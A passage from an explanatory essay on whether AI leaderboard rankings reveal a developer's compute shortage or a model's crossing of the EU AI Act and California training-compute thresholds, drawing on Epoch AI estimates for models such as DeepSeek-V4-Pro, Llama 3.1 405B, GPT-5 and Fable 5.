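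The claim that a developer ranks low because it lacks compute is more believable when the developer stays behind through several releases and there is separate evidence about its chips. Z.ai comes closer to meeting that standard than Meta did, because Reuters reported that Z.ai had postponed releases for lack of advanced chips. Rank alone wouldn't have distinguished the two companies. A developer that is short of chips may not be far behind, as Moonshot's lead over three larger American companies in August suggests.

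### "A high rank means the model crossed a legal threshold"

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 1e25 FLOP to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as safety testing and incident reporting. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 1e26 FLOP. Both thresholds are based on compute, so a high benchmark score is at best indirect evidence that a model has crossed either one.

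Six of the twelve models from 2025 have recorded compute above 1e25 FLOP, and their average ECI score is 143.3. The other six have less compute and average 142.4. Among the 36 possible pairs of one model from each group, the model with more compute scored higher in 19, about what chance would give. A low score also doesn't mean a model used less than 1e25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8e25 FLOP, but in the September data it scores 17 points below DeepSeek-V3.2, which used 4.2e24.

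Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained with 9.7e24 FLOP, 3% below the Act's threshold, but labels the estimate as possibly off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-5 scored within a point of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, apparently with more than six times the threshold compute. The Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training, while Epoch lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so fine-tuning could put a model over the threshold without changing the figure in Epoch's main column.

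The inference is sounder for the strongest models of 2026. Fable 5's range of 2e25 to 1.4e28 FLOP lies entirely above the EU threshold of 1e25 but extends to both sides of the 1e26 threshold. The lower end is not far above the EU threshold, and a range derived from twelve models should probably be wider. However, Anthropic's fleet could have performed 1e25 FLOP in a few hours, so there is no practical reason to expect Fable 5 to have stayed below that. A score about 13 points above the best model known to have used around 1e25 FLOP is therefore decent evidence that a model crossed the EU threshold, while a score in the middle of the ranking is almost no evidence of it.

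Counts of models above a threshold have the same gap in their data. Epoch AI identifies Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model in its database with an estimate above 1e26 FLOP, and it projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. These numbers cover only notable, publicly announced models whose compute Epoch can estimate. Using benchmark scores to fill in the missing models would make the count look more complete, but it would then partly measure performance instead of training compute. Under the Act, the developer has to notify the European Commission when a model meets the threshold, and the developer's records of the training run are much better evidence of compute than any leaderboard.
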